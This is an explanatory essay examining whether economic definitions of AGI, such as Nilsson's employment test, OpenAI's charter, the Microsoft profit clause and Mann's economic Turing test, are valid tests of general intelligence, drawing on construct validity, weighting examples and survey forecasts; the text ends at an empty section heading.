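# Are economic definitions of AGI, such as earning money on crowd platforms, valid tests of general intelligence?

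## What would make a test of general intelligence valid?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intellectual ability, usually compared with a human's. A few researchers began using the term around the turn of the century. It now appears in company charters and government strategies, but its users disagree about what would count as AGI. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

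Some proposals define AGI as AI that can do most paid work, hold ordinary jobs or earn a set sum of money, perhaps on a crowd platform. Crowd platforms are websites, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Upwork, where clients post small tasks or projects and remote workers do them for pay. An advantage of these definitions is that money and jobs can be counted. Whether counting them reveals anything about general intelligence depends on what "general" means and on what makes a test measure what its users believe it measures.

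### Narrow and general systems

The word "general" entered the field partly as a complaint about narrow AI systems. By the late 1990s, the most famous systems each did one thing. IBM's Deep Blue, which defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term "artificial general intelligence" as an attempt to return to the original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, remembers it as a pejorative implying that everyone working on limited problems was wasting their time, although some of that work later helped the whole field.

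*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2026 paper, came up with the term independently a few years after Gubrud, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that the working title was "Real AI", which seemed too provocative. "Strong AI" was another option, but philosophers already used it for John Searle's hypothesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind should be assumed to have one.

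The two early definitions differ in whether they require a system to handle new kinds of problems. Gubrud described systems that rival the brain and that people could use in nearly any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. This is already close to an economic definition, because it depends on machines replacing people. Goertzel and Pennachin wanted systems that could also learn to handle kinds of problems they had no information about when they were built. "Generality" here follows their definition and means the ability to handle tasks for which a system was not prepared. Some authors instead equate generality with breadth, the number and variety of tasks a system can already do.

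A system's generality is separate from how well it performs. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. By that reasoning, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived with those early models, while other researchers Musser interviewed deny that even the 2026 systems are general.

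A list of accomplishments may not settle the dispute, as a thought experiment in *What is AGI?* shows. The paper is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In the thought experiment, engineers combine the best narrow programs into one "Kludge AI", which is terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. Individual people have much the same profile, but MIRI argues that the Kludge AI would lack the capacity to take on more or less arbitrary problems or to apply what it learned in one domain to another. Someone who saw only its results on familiar tasks might never notice that it lacked these abilities.

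Some psychologists doubt that general intelligence exists to be tested. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that neither machines nor people have it. Different problems call for different abilities, and these can compete. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. The objection would succeed if "general" had to mean "good at everything". But Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general and claims only that some are more general than others. That comparison gives a test something to measure, though it makes any single pass mark look somewhat arbitrary.

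### From any human task to paid work

The set of tasks a machine must master to count as AGI has shrunk over time. Science News describes three stages in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025). At first, AGI meant a machine that could perform any task a human could, including physical ones such as making coffee or fixing a car. Most of the field then narrowed the definition to tasks a person could do at a computer. More recently, some have asked only for most of the "economically valuable" tasks among those, which is roughly the standard in OpenAI's charter of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

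According to Mitchell, definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks because robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs while software improved quickly. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a proposal built on tests of human cognitive abilities, gives a more principled reason for leaving out motor skills, which is that it aims to measure the mind rather than the quality of its actuators and sensors. The step from computer tasks to economically valuable ones needs a different defence, because a task's market value depends on buyers and sellers as well as on the mind that performs it.

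### Definition, test and milestone

Arguments about AGI often confuse definitions, tests and milestones. A definition states what AGI is. A test is a procedure for finding out whether a particular system is AGI. A milestone is an event worth forecasting or preparing for, regardless of what it shows about minds.

MIRI's essay begins with an idea of general intelligence, the capacity for efficient optimisation across domains, and then lists possible checks. A robot might enter an unfamiliar house and work out how to make coffee, or enrol at a university and earn a degree, or AI programs might show that they could automate economically important jobs. A degree would be evidence of general intelligence rather than part of what the term means. Yet MIRI calls these checks "operational definitions", which begins to blur that distinction.

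*Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports two economic milestones, which work differently from tests. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI", which arrives once AI agents could get themselves hired for half of all jobs, weighted by money. According to leaked documents, the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI tied the declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits. An accountant could verify the profit without taking any view on intelligence, which is useful in a contract. Mann's term is more careful because it names the event after its effect on the world and leaves out "general intelligence".

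Conversely, a test can measure cognitive ability well without predicting economic events. *A Definition of AGI* distinguishes human-level AI from "economy-level AI" and disclaims any direct prediction of automation. Burnell and colleagues likewise recommend cognitive tests for explaining why a system fails, and trials in real deployments for predicting economic impact.

Much of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived comes from leaving the term undefined. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on psychometric profile or learning efficiency. Economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that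 AI was actually replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and used sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results carry little weight for the systems of late 2026. The differences between the results are harder to dismiss, because the families measure different quantities.

Defining "AGI" as "a system that does most paid work" avoids the question of validity, because any system that does most paid work is then AGI and no evidence could show otherwise. But under this definition, calling a machine AGI does not justify concluding that it will also cope with a new science, an unfamiliar emergency or a job that does not exist yet. People who announce AGI usually want their listeners to draw conclusions of that kind, and anyone who draws them is treating paid work as a test of something other than the ability to do paid work.

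### Construct validity

General intelligence can't be observed directly, and psychologists have dealt with this problem for most of a century. They call such a property a construct, and a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the property it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies this idea to AI, with intelligence as its example. A model that does well on a benchmark with high construct validity for intelligence is in some sense intelligent, but if the validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

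*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) gives the standard account of how tests go wrong. A test may leave out part of the property it is meant to measure, as when a language exam never requires anyone to speak. Messick calls this construct underrepresentation. The score may also depend on something other than that property, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance. This can lower the scores of pupils who know history but read poorly, if the history paper is written in difficult prose, or raise the score of a musician who has already practised the piece in a sight-reading test. Most tests have both faults to some degree. Realistic simulations of working life do too, since a rich setting also supplies clues and obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

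Messick also points out that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, so the same score can support one interpretation and fail another. For example, difficult prose is a fair part of a subject exam if the only aim is to predict who will do well in a job that requires reading as well as knowledge of the subject. Similarly, for an economist who wants to forecast unemployment from AI, licensing rules and customers' distrust of machines belong in the measurement, because they affect how many people lose their jobs. For someone who wants to know how intelligent the machine is, those same factors contaminate the measurement. An economic measure could therefore be an excellent milestone for AI's effect on work even if it is a poor test of intelligence.

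Other tests of AI also face this difficulty. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models and found weaknesses in almost all of them. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Of those that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a contested definition. Broader claims raise greater concern. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) recounts that Raji and co-authors called it "dangerous and deceptive" to present a benchmark as a measure of general ability.

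### False passes and false fails

A test with a pass mark can be invalid in two ways. It can pass a system that lacks the property it is meant to measure (a false pass), or fail a system that has it (a false fail). Chess is the classic example of a false pass.

For decades many people believed that only a generally intelligent machine could play superb chess. In 1958 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor" (quoted by MIRI). In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine ultra-intelligence very near. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), as Ernest Davis of New York University recalls, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that programs able to beat anyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence" and might decline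 a game because they would rather discuss poetry.

The argument for this belief was that chess allows too many continuations for the computers of the time to search them all, so strong play seemed to require something like human judgement. A machine with that judgement in chess might well have it elsewhere. The Computer History Museum notes that the pioneers saw the search problem early. Claude Shannon suggested using human knowledge of the game to discard most branches, and Newell and Simon proposed rules of thumb like those people use.

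Deep Blue showed that a computer could win at chess without general intelligence. According to the Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines*, IBM gave it a guide to opening moves and a scheme for rating positions that drew on the knowledge of the chess expert Joel Benjamin, and then relied on the computer's speed. Kasparov, the world champion, mistook one odd move for a sign of human intelligence, but the program had failed to settle on a best move and a safeguard had made it play one at random.

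Newell, Shaw and Simon recognized a gap in their own reasoning. They wrote that someone might find a device that was to chess what the wheel is to the human leg, highly effective but quite unlike the original, though they added that nothing of the sort was in sight. A feat is evidence of general intelligence only if no narrow method can achieve it, and failing to think of such a method is weak evidence that none exists. Chess is one game with fixed rules, and a single trick that covered thousands of occupations is much harder to imagine, so the history of chess does not refute a test based on paid work. But the test's defenders still have to explain why no narrow method could pass it.

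Chess produces false fails just as easily, since a brilliant physicist who never learned the rules would lose to a schoolchild. Similarly, Google wrote in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that specialised engines such as Stockfish would beat every frontier language model "without a doubt", because nobody builds those models for one particular game. Losing to Stockfish is therefore poor evidence against a model's general intelligence.

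### Four questions for any proposed test

These distinctions yield four questions to put to a test of AGI, whether it counts dollars, jobs or correct answers.

- Does passing suffice? One looks for a system that could pass while lacking generality, as Deep Blue did at chess.
- Is passing necessary? One looks for a generally intelligent system, or a person, that would fail.
- Can developers prepare a system for the test? Burnell and colleagues recommend private, held-out tasks, meaning tasks kept out of a system's training and unknown to its makers, because a system that has already met the solutions reveals little about general intelligence by repeating them.
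- Does the score move for reasons unrelated to ability? A simple check is to hold the system fixed and change the world around it. If a freelance platform raises its fees overnight, an AI that sells its work there earns less in the morning, and it is exactly as intelligent as it was the day before.

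## How do the main economic definitions of AGI differ?

These questions can't be answered until someone chooses a definition of AGI. Six economic definitions still come up in arguments about whether AGI has arrived. They all refer to work, jobs or money, but a system could satisfy one and fall far short of another. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers when two of these definitions would be met, and the forecasts in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* were 69 years apart.

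### From the employment test to the profit threshold

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the employment test in 2005 to replace the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, quotes his original wording: "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans." Nilsson set no pass mark, but suggested measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could perform acceptably. The sample occupations in his lecture slides included desk jobs, such as receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, and physical ones, such as housekeeping cleaner.

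According to MIRI, Nilsson softened the test within the same proposal. He first required programs to do the jobs, then decided to "finesse" the question of whether anyone had actually automated them and require only the capability. This was partly because he thought many of today's jobs would probably disappear anyway, as buggy-whip manufacturing did. MIRI's essay, whose author leaned towards the employment test as a working definition, also suggests how to run it. Examiners would list economically important jobs and set a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence.

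OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test because the machine has to outperform people, not just do acceptable work, but looser because it only has to do so at "most" work. The charter doesn't define "most", "humans" or "economically valuable", and it doesn't exclude manual labour.

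People who cite the charter often change its definition of AGI. Fortune (2025) paraphrased it as performing most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as or better than a human, which excludes manual work and requires AI only to match a human. OpenAI has loosened the definition too. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the term to mean "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no reference to the economy. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026 by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeats the mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity but does not define AGI.

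Two further definitions come from a series of surveys run in 2016, 2022 and 2023, most recently by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her co-authors. Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when "full automation of labour" would arrive, defined as when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues told both groups to ignore anything for which being human is itself the advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", meaning whether AI could do the work rather than whether anyone uses it to do so.

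Ben Mann's economic Turing test (2025) again involves a client. *Economic Turing Test*, a set of unsigned notes on Mann's proposal, describes someone who contracts an agent for a particular job for one to three months and learns only afterwards that it was a machine. In *Pathways to AGI*'s version, the agent passes for that job if it is hired without revealing what it is. The threshold for transformative AI is a pass in 50% of "money-weighted" jobs. This could be measured with a representative basket of jobs, similar to the baskets of goods that statisticians use to compare purchasing power across countries. Mann also watches for a cruder sign, world economic growth above roughly 10% a year, compared with about 3% now.

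The profit threshold comes from an undisclosed 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, which The Information reported on in December 2024. Under the key passage, quoted in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. Those profits came to about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the agreement also required AI that could outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, a condition close to the charter's definition.

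The $100 billion figure therefore came from a promise to investors. If OpenAI had promised its backers half as much, the profit threshold for AGI would have been half as high, with no change in what its systems could do. The reported wording is also harder to check than a plain profit target, because "the ability to generate" profits requires a judgement about what a system could earn. *Pathways to AGI*, by Fletcher and Khan, adds that it is unclear what it would mean for an AI itself to generate a profit, as opposed to its maker selling a popular product.

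### What happened to the Microsoft agreement

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. Willison explains that for years afterwards, a clause in their agreement would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI arrived. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened. Fortune reports that this caused tension and that Microsoft was reportedly worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Fletcher and Khan warn that attaching money to a threshold may instead reward delay and vagueness about what a system can do.

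Under a new agreement with Microsoft, dated 28 October 2025, OpenAI no longer had the final say on whether it had reached AGI. If it declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. According to OpenAI (2025), the company would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the verification or 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products no longer depended on whether AGI had been verified. They ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI.

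The panel's role was short-lived. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but on 27 April they announced new terms. Microsoft (2026) stated that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) conclude that the AGI clause no longer applies. This inference is strong because the payments now have a cap and an end date, and the licence also has an end date.

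The sums involved help explain the change. David Prior (2026) of the Foreign Policy Journal reported that Microsoft booked $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share, in the year to June 2026. Microsoft gave greater predictability as a reason for the new terms. The companies may simply have struck a better bargain, so this doesn't prove that the definition was unworkable. Still, both had strong reasons to make an economic definition of AGI precise, and they tried a dollar figure and then a panel before settling on fixed dates.

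### Six choices behind each definition

Defining AGI by paid work requires at least six choices: which work counts, how to weight it, which humans to compare the machine with, how much is enough, whether feasibility or adoption matters, and whether one system must do everything. These choices are often unstated, so the table gives the most natural reading of each.

| Definition | Which work | Weighting | Human standard | Threshold | Feasibility or adoption | One system or many |
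|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | Ordinary jobs, including manual ones | Not stated | Acceptable work | None; progress is a fraction of jobs | Feasibility | Many allowed |
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Not stated | Better than "humans" | Most | Feasibility, by implication | Not stated |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | Not needed | Better and cheaper than human workers | All | Feasibility | Many allowed |
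| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Not needed | Better and cheaper than human workers | All | Feasibility | Many allowed |
| Economic Turing test | Jobs that a client can contract out | Money | Good enough to hire | Half | Feasibility, shown by hiring | Not stated |
| Profit threshold | Commercially valuable work | Profit | Better than humans | Most, plus about $100 billion | Feasibility in the wording; profit depends on customers | Many allowed |

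Newer proposals, such as Mustafa Suleyman's $1 million test, Andrew Ng's test and Google DeepMind's economic thresholds, have to settle the same points.

A definition of AGI that counts tasks can give a very different result from one that counts whole occupations. Suppose an AI can do 60% of the tasks in every occupation but needs a person for the rest. It would score 60% under the first definition and zero under the second, because it cannot do all the tasks in any occupation.

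The human standard is equally open to interpretation. Fletcher and Khan point out that "humans" could mean the best person at each task, a randomly chosen person or an average. MIRI admits that its battery of vocational exams would be a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass them all. It argues that many unusually able people could pass nearly any one of the exams given a lifetime to train for it, and that a generally intelligent machine should be able to train itself much faster. This defends the exams as a test of learning ability, but they would measure only what the machine could do when it took them.

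Some definitions also limit how much the system can cost to run. The most fully specified recent one is in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), which describes a survey of AI experts and of forecasters with strong track records. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A machine that did every job superbly at twice a worker's wage would meet this cost condition but fail both of the definitions that Grace and colleagues used. If the price of computing then fell by two thirds, the machine would meet those definitions too, even though its abilities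 had not changed.

The share of paid tasks that a definition requires AI to do can move the expected date of AGI by decades. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of the tasks that humans are paid to do could feasibly be automated by AI. The median answer was 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. By these answers, AI would be able to do "most" of the tasks within a decade. The median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do 90% of the tasks in 25 years, and 99% in 50 years.

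Definitions based on feasibility require different evidence from those based on adoption. The evidence of labour replacement that Aguilera Briones found missing is relevant to definitions based on adoption. Nilsson's revised test and both survey definitions require trials in which machines attempt the work, which a country could run even if it banned AI from every workplace. Mann's test falls between the two, because a client has to take the agent on for a trial but nobody has to reorganise a company around it. The unsigned notes on his proposal record the objection that it conflates capability with economic integration, because an agent might be able to do half of all jobs while organisations are too slow to employ it.

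Few of the definitions clearly require a single system. The definition of full automation of labour is the most permissive, since it requires only that someone could build machines for any given occupation. Several hundred specialised machines, one per occupation, would satisfy it. Together they would be a very large version of MIRI's Kludge AI, and none of them would need to be able to learn anything new. The Forecasting Research Institute rules this out by requiring one commercially available system to meet the standard in every non-physical occupation.

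### How weighting decides the verdict

If a definition of AGI requires a system to do "all" tasks, their weights don't matter, but if it requires "half" or "most", the weights can determine whether a system qualifies. For example, an economy might have 100 workers: 50 clerks who earn $30,000 a year, 30 programmers who earn $120,000 and 20 nurses who earn $80,000. The clerks are half the workers but together earn $1.5 million of the $6.7 million total, while the programmers earn $3.6 million and the nurses $1.6 million.

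Suppose one AI system can do all of the clerks' work and nothing else, and another can do all of the programmers' work and nothing else.

| Way of counting | AI that does only clerks' work | AI that does only programmers' work |
|---|---|---|
| Share of workers | 50% | 30% |
| Share of wages | 22% | 54% |
| Share of occupations | 33% | 33% |
| Share of workers, leaving out nurses | 63% | 38% |
| Share of wages, leaving out nurses | 29% | 71% |

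Under Mann's rule, which requires half of all jobs weighted by money, the programming system qualifies as transformative AI and the clerical system falls far short. If jobs are weighted by number of workers instead, the clerical system reaches half and the programming system reaches only 30%. Neither reaches half if each occupation counts equally. OpenAI's charter doesn't specify the weights, so "most economically valuable work" could refer to any of these measures. The word "valuable" suggests weighting by wages, but it could equally describe which work is eligible, without specifying how to count it.

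Leaving out nursing, because much of it is physical, raises the clerical system's coverage to 63% of the remaining workers. That is enough to count as "most", although the system's abilities have not changed. Moving from all work to computer work raises the score of every system that has no body, which is why the move matters so much for claims that AGI is here. The notes on Mann's test include a related criticism, that weighting by money favours white-collar work, where AI has advanced fastest.

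The AI itself can also change the weights. Suppose the programming system becomes cheap and programmers' pay drops to $30,000. Their share of all wages falls from 54% to 22.5%, and a system that passed Mann's threshold last year fails it this year. Farming shows the same effect over a longer period. More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, and machines now do much of that work, but nobody would say that farm machinery performs most of today's valuable work. A definition with a fractional threshold must therefore specify a date for its weights as well as a unit. Using wages from before automation at least prevents a system from failing because it lowered the pay for the work it automated.

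In this small economy, a system that can do only one job can pass. Real economies have hundreds of occupations, and none accounts for half of all wages, so a system would need far more breadth to pass. But in an economy of any size, two systems can swap ranks when the weights change from number of workers to wages, and general intelligence is not supposed to depend on that choice.

### The 69-year gap

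Forecasts for the survey definitions differ widely, even though these definitions all avoid the weighting problem by requiring machines to do everything. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would be feasible by 2047, and the same chance for full automation of labour by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

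Other surveys in the series found a similar gap. In the first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers gave full automation of labour, meaning machines that can do every job, a 50% chance within 122 years. That was far later than their forecast for high-level machine intelligence, which can do every task. In 2022 the forecasts were 2164 for full automation and 2060 for high-level machine intelligence. By 2023 the forecast for full automation had moved 48 years closer, and the one for high-level machine intelligence 13 years closer.

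These pairs of dates are hard to reconcile. A job such as surgery consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job too. Full automation should then arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, or very soon after if combining tasks into a job adds some difficulty. Grace and colleagues make much the same argument and call the result surprising. They do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities.

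One difference is that only the question about high-level machine intelligence told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That could explain the whole 69-year gap only if researchers expected a very severe disruption. The order of the questions may matter more. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last. Someone who has just thought about the hardest case will probably give a later date for full automation. The largest group of answers named computer and mathematical occupations, so many of these AI researchers expected work much like their own to be among the last automated.

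Grace and colleagues also suspect that people read the two questions differently. Respondents may have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. Or they may have read "full automation" as a claim about adoption, despite being told not to. In either case, they were making one of the six choices themselves, and their choice depended on whether the question asked about occupations or tasks.

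The way a question is asked can change the answer even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents a set of years and asked for the probability of reaching the milestone by each. They gave the other half probabilities and asked for years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first method put the 50% date 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away, so part of any gap between surveys may come from the method of asking. But this 17-year difference is much smaller than the 69-year gap between the two definitions, and the survey used both methods for both definitions and gave them equal weight.

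Even specialists misstate the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasts and forecasting methods, treats the gap as a framing effect, but it describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The survey's definition required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Readers of the review could easily conclude that the gap merely reflects the difference between "most" and "all", but it is puzzling because both of the survey's definitions required "all".

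If the two definitions describe the same event, it makes sense to pool the answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes pooling them, with moderate confidence that this is an improvement. A pooled date would at least stop people from quoting whichever number suits them. But if respondents had adoption or robots in mind for only one of the questions, pooling would average forecasts of two different things.

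Newer forecasts exist, but not of this pair. In July 2025, Grace replied to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon, but reviews from 2026 still rely on the 2023 figures. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for forecasts using its own definition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Forecasters with strong track records said 2047.

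On most points, this definition is easier to satisfy than high-level machine intelligence. It excludes physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and lets the machine cost five times as much as a person, though its comparison with the 90th percentile may be harder to meet. The experts still gave a date three years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence, even though the easier definition and more than two years of rapid progress would suggest an earlier one. The panels were different, and the newer question also required a majority of experts to agree that AGI had arrived, which may take longer than building it.

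The forecast dates may already be too late. The same experts' median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR reported a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

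## Why define general intelligence by paid work?

Companies and forecasters have struggled to make economic definitions precise, but researchers have kept using paid work to define general intelligence for two decades. They argue that paid work is varied, that paying clients judge it honestly, that automating it affects everyone, and that forecasts about it can be proved right or wrong. Some add that "AGI" is simply an economic term. Only some of these are reasons to think that a machine that can do the work is generally intelligent.

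### The variety of jobs

Nilsson's argument relied on the variety of jobs people do. The sample in his 2005 paper, which the Foresight Institute reproduces, included roofer's helper, geographer, small engine repairer, and marriage and family counsellor. He expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate them all. He answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" and pointed out that humans do all of those jobs.

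Jobs also last for months, unlike exams. In *Beyond the Turing Test*, a 2023 post on the blog amistrongeryet, Steve Newman observed that GPT-4 did best on "shallow" questions that need little background. Deciding how a company should change its product plan after a competitor's announcement needs more, because a good answer draws on what an employee has learned about the company over time. Newman proposed replacing the Turing test with the ability to hold down a job. This strengthens the case for paid work, since a long job can test planning and learning as well as breadth.

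But Nilsson's reasoning makes the ability to do most paid work a necessary condition for human-level AI, not a sufficient one. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) quote his summary that real human-level AI "would necessarily imply" that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. If he is right, a machine that can't do most of those tasks has not reached human level. Concluding that a machine which can do them has reached human level requires the further assumption that no collection of narrow skills could cover most paid work.

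Nilsson did not assert this premise. In the same summary, he mentioned special-purpose systems as another way to pursue automation, but argued for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of thousands of jobs. He cared how a machine gained the ability to do a job, whereas his employment test counts only the jobs machines can do.

When Adams and colleagues wrote, the premise seemed fairly safe. IBM's Watson had just beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but adapting its technology to insurance or a call centre would have taken significant reprogramming. They compared this to performing brain surgery on a person who faces a new kind of task. If every occupation needed that much reprogramming, automating most of them one at a time would be impractically slow.

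Driving is paid work that a narrow method can automate. In its essay, MIRI imagines an AI scientist from the 1960s who hears about Google's driverless car and concludes that AGI has arrived, because the car has to act on its own, at speed, in an unpredictable world. But Google had used what MIRI calls "cheats", such as mapping almost every road and parking lot in the country beforehand. The car didn't need to be able to do any other job.

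Wages also give developers a reason to build narrow systems. Suppose 100,000 people work in an occupation and earn $50,000 each, for a total of $5 billion a year. A company could spend $1 billion preparing a system for that occupation alone and recover the money by capturing a fifth of one year's wages. It could then do the same for the next occupation. Developers would have no such financial incentive to prepare a separate system for each part of a test made of unpaid puzzles.

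In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) expect specialized systems to outcompete general ones. With finite resources, they argue, a system that concentrates on one task can usually improve at it more than a system that also has to cover unrelated tasks, and competition will favour the better performer. If they are right, the best way to automate an economy may be with many specialized systems. This isn't certain, because maintaining thousands of separate systems also costs money, and skills learned in one job often help in another.

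The premise is therefore plausible but unproven, and it matters how the machine prepared. If one system takes up unfamiliar jobs much as a new employee would, general intelligence is the obvious explanation. If an industry has spent years and billions of dollars on each job in turn, the same list of jobs is much weaker evidence. (Whether one system with a great many trained skills thereby counts as general is a separate question.)

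Andrew Ng's *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) proposes a test meant to limit such preparation. A judge designs several days of remote work and reveals nothing in advance. The machine might train as a call centre operator and then take calls, with feedback throughout, and it passes if it does as well as a skilled human. A single trial would still prove little, because a system that could handle 70% of the jobs judges might choose would pass one random trial 70% of the time. It would pass ten in a row only about 3% of the time.

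Employers rarely worry about any of this when they hire people. Newman quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who observed that we can guess a person's wider competence from one performance, but that this doesn't work for AI programs, whose competence may be extremely narrow. Davis, writing for the OECD, makes a similar point about exams, whose designers assume that all test-takers share the basic features of human intelligence.

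### Clients as examiners

AI developers choose many of the tests they report and know what is in them. Ng complains that most benchmarks have fixed questions, so teams end up tuning their models to those questions, at least indirectly. Clients, by contrast, set tasks because they need the work done, and lose money if they accept bad work.

By Newman's definition, an AI reaches human level at a task when it performs so well that people no longer get hired to do it. He calls this standard objective and unambiguous, and says that clever demonstrations and cherry-picked examples cannot satisfy it. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) also want tests made of real tasks that people value, even if other measures are easier to automate. They count social and artistic value as well as economic value.

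A client's incentive to judge work honestly is of little use if the client can't tell whether the work is good. Clients can easily see that a logo is ugly, but they may not notice a gap in a contract for years. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, so machines can do a growing amount of work that people can't afford to check. They warn that unverified use of AI could fill the economy with "counterfeit utility". Their paper is theoretical and doesn't show how often clients are mistaken now, but it suggests that the problem will grow as machines take on harder work.

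Clients also weigh quality against price. Newman admits that AI might replace some workers before it can match them, because it is cheap, fast and available all day. He expects the effect to be limited, since cheap but shoddy work outcompetes better work in relatively few jobs.

Independent grading makes a score more trustworthy, but it doesn't determine what the score is evidence of. Kasparov had every reason to expose Deep Blue's weaknesses and was about as well qualified to do so as anyone alive. Deep Blue beat him fairly, even though it had no general intelligence.

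### Effects on society

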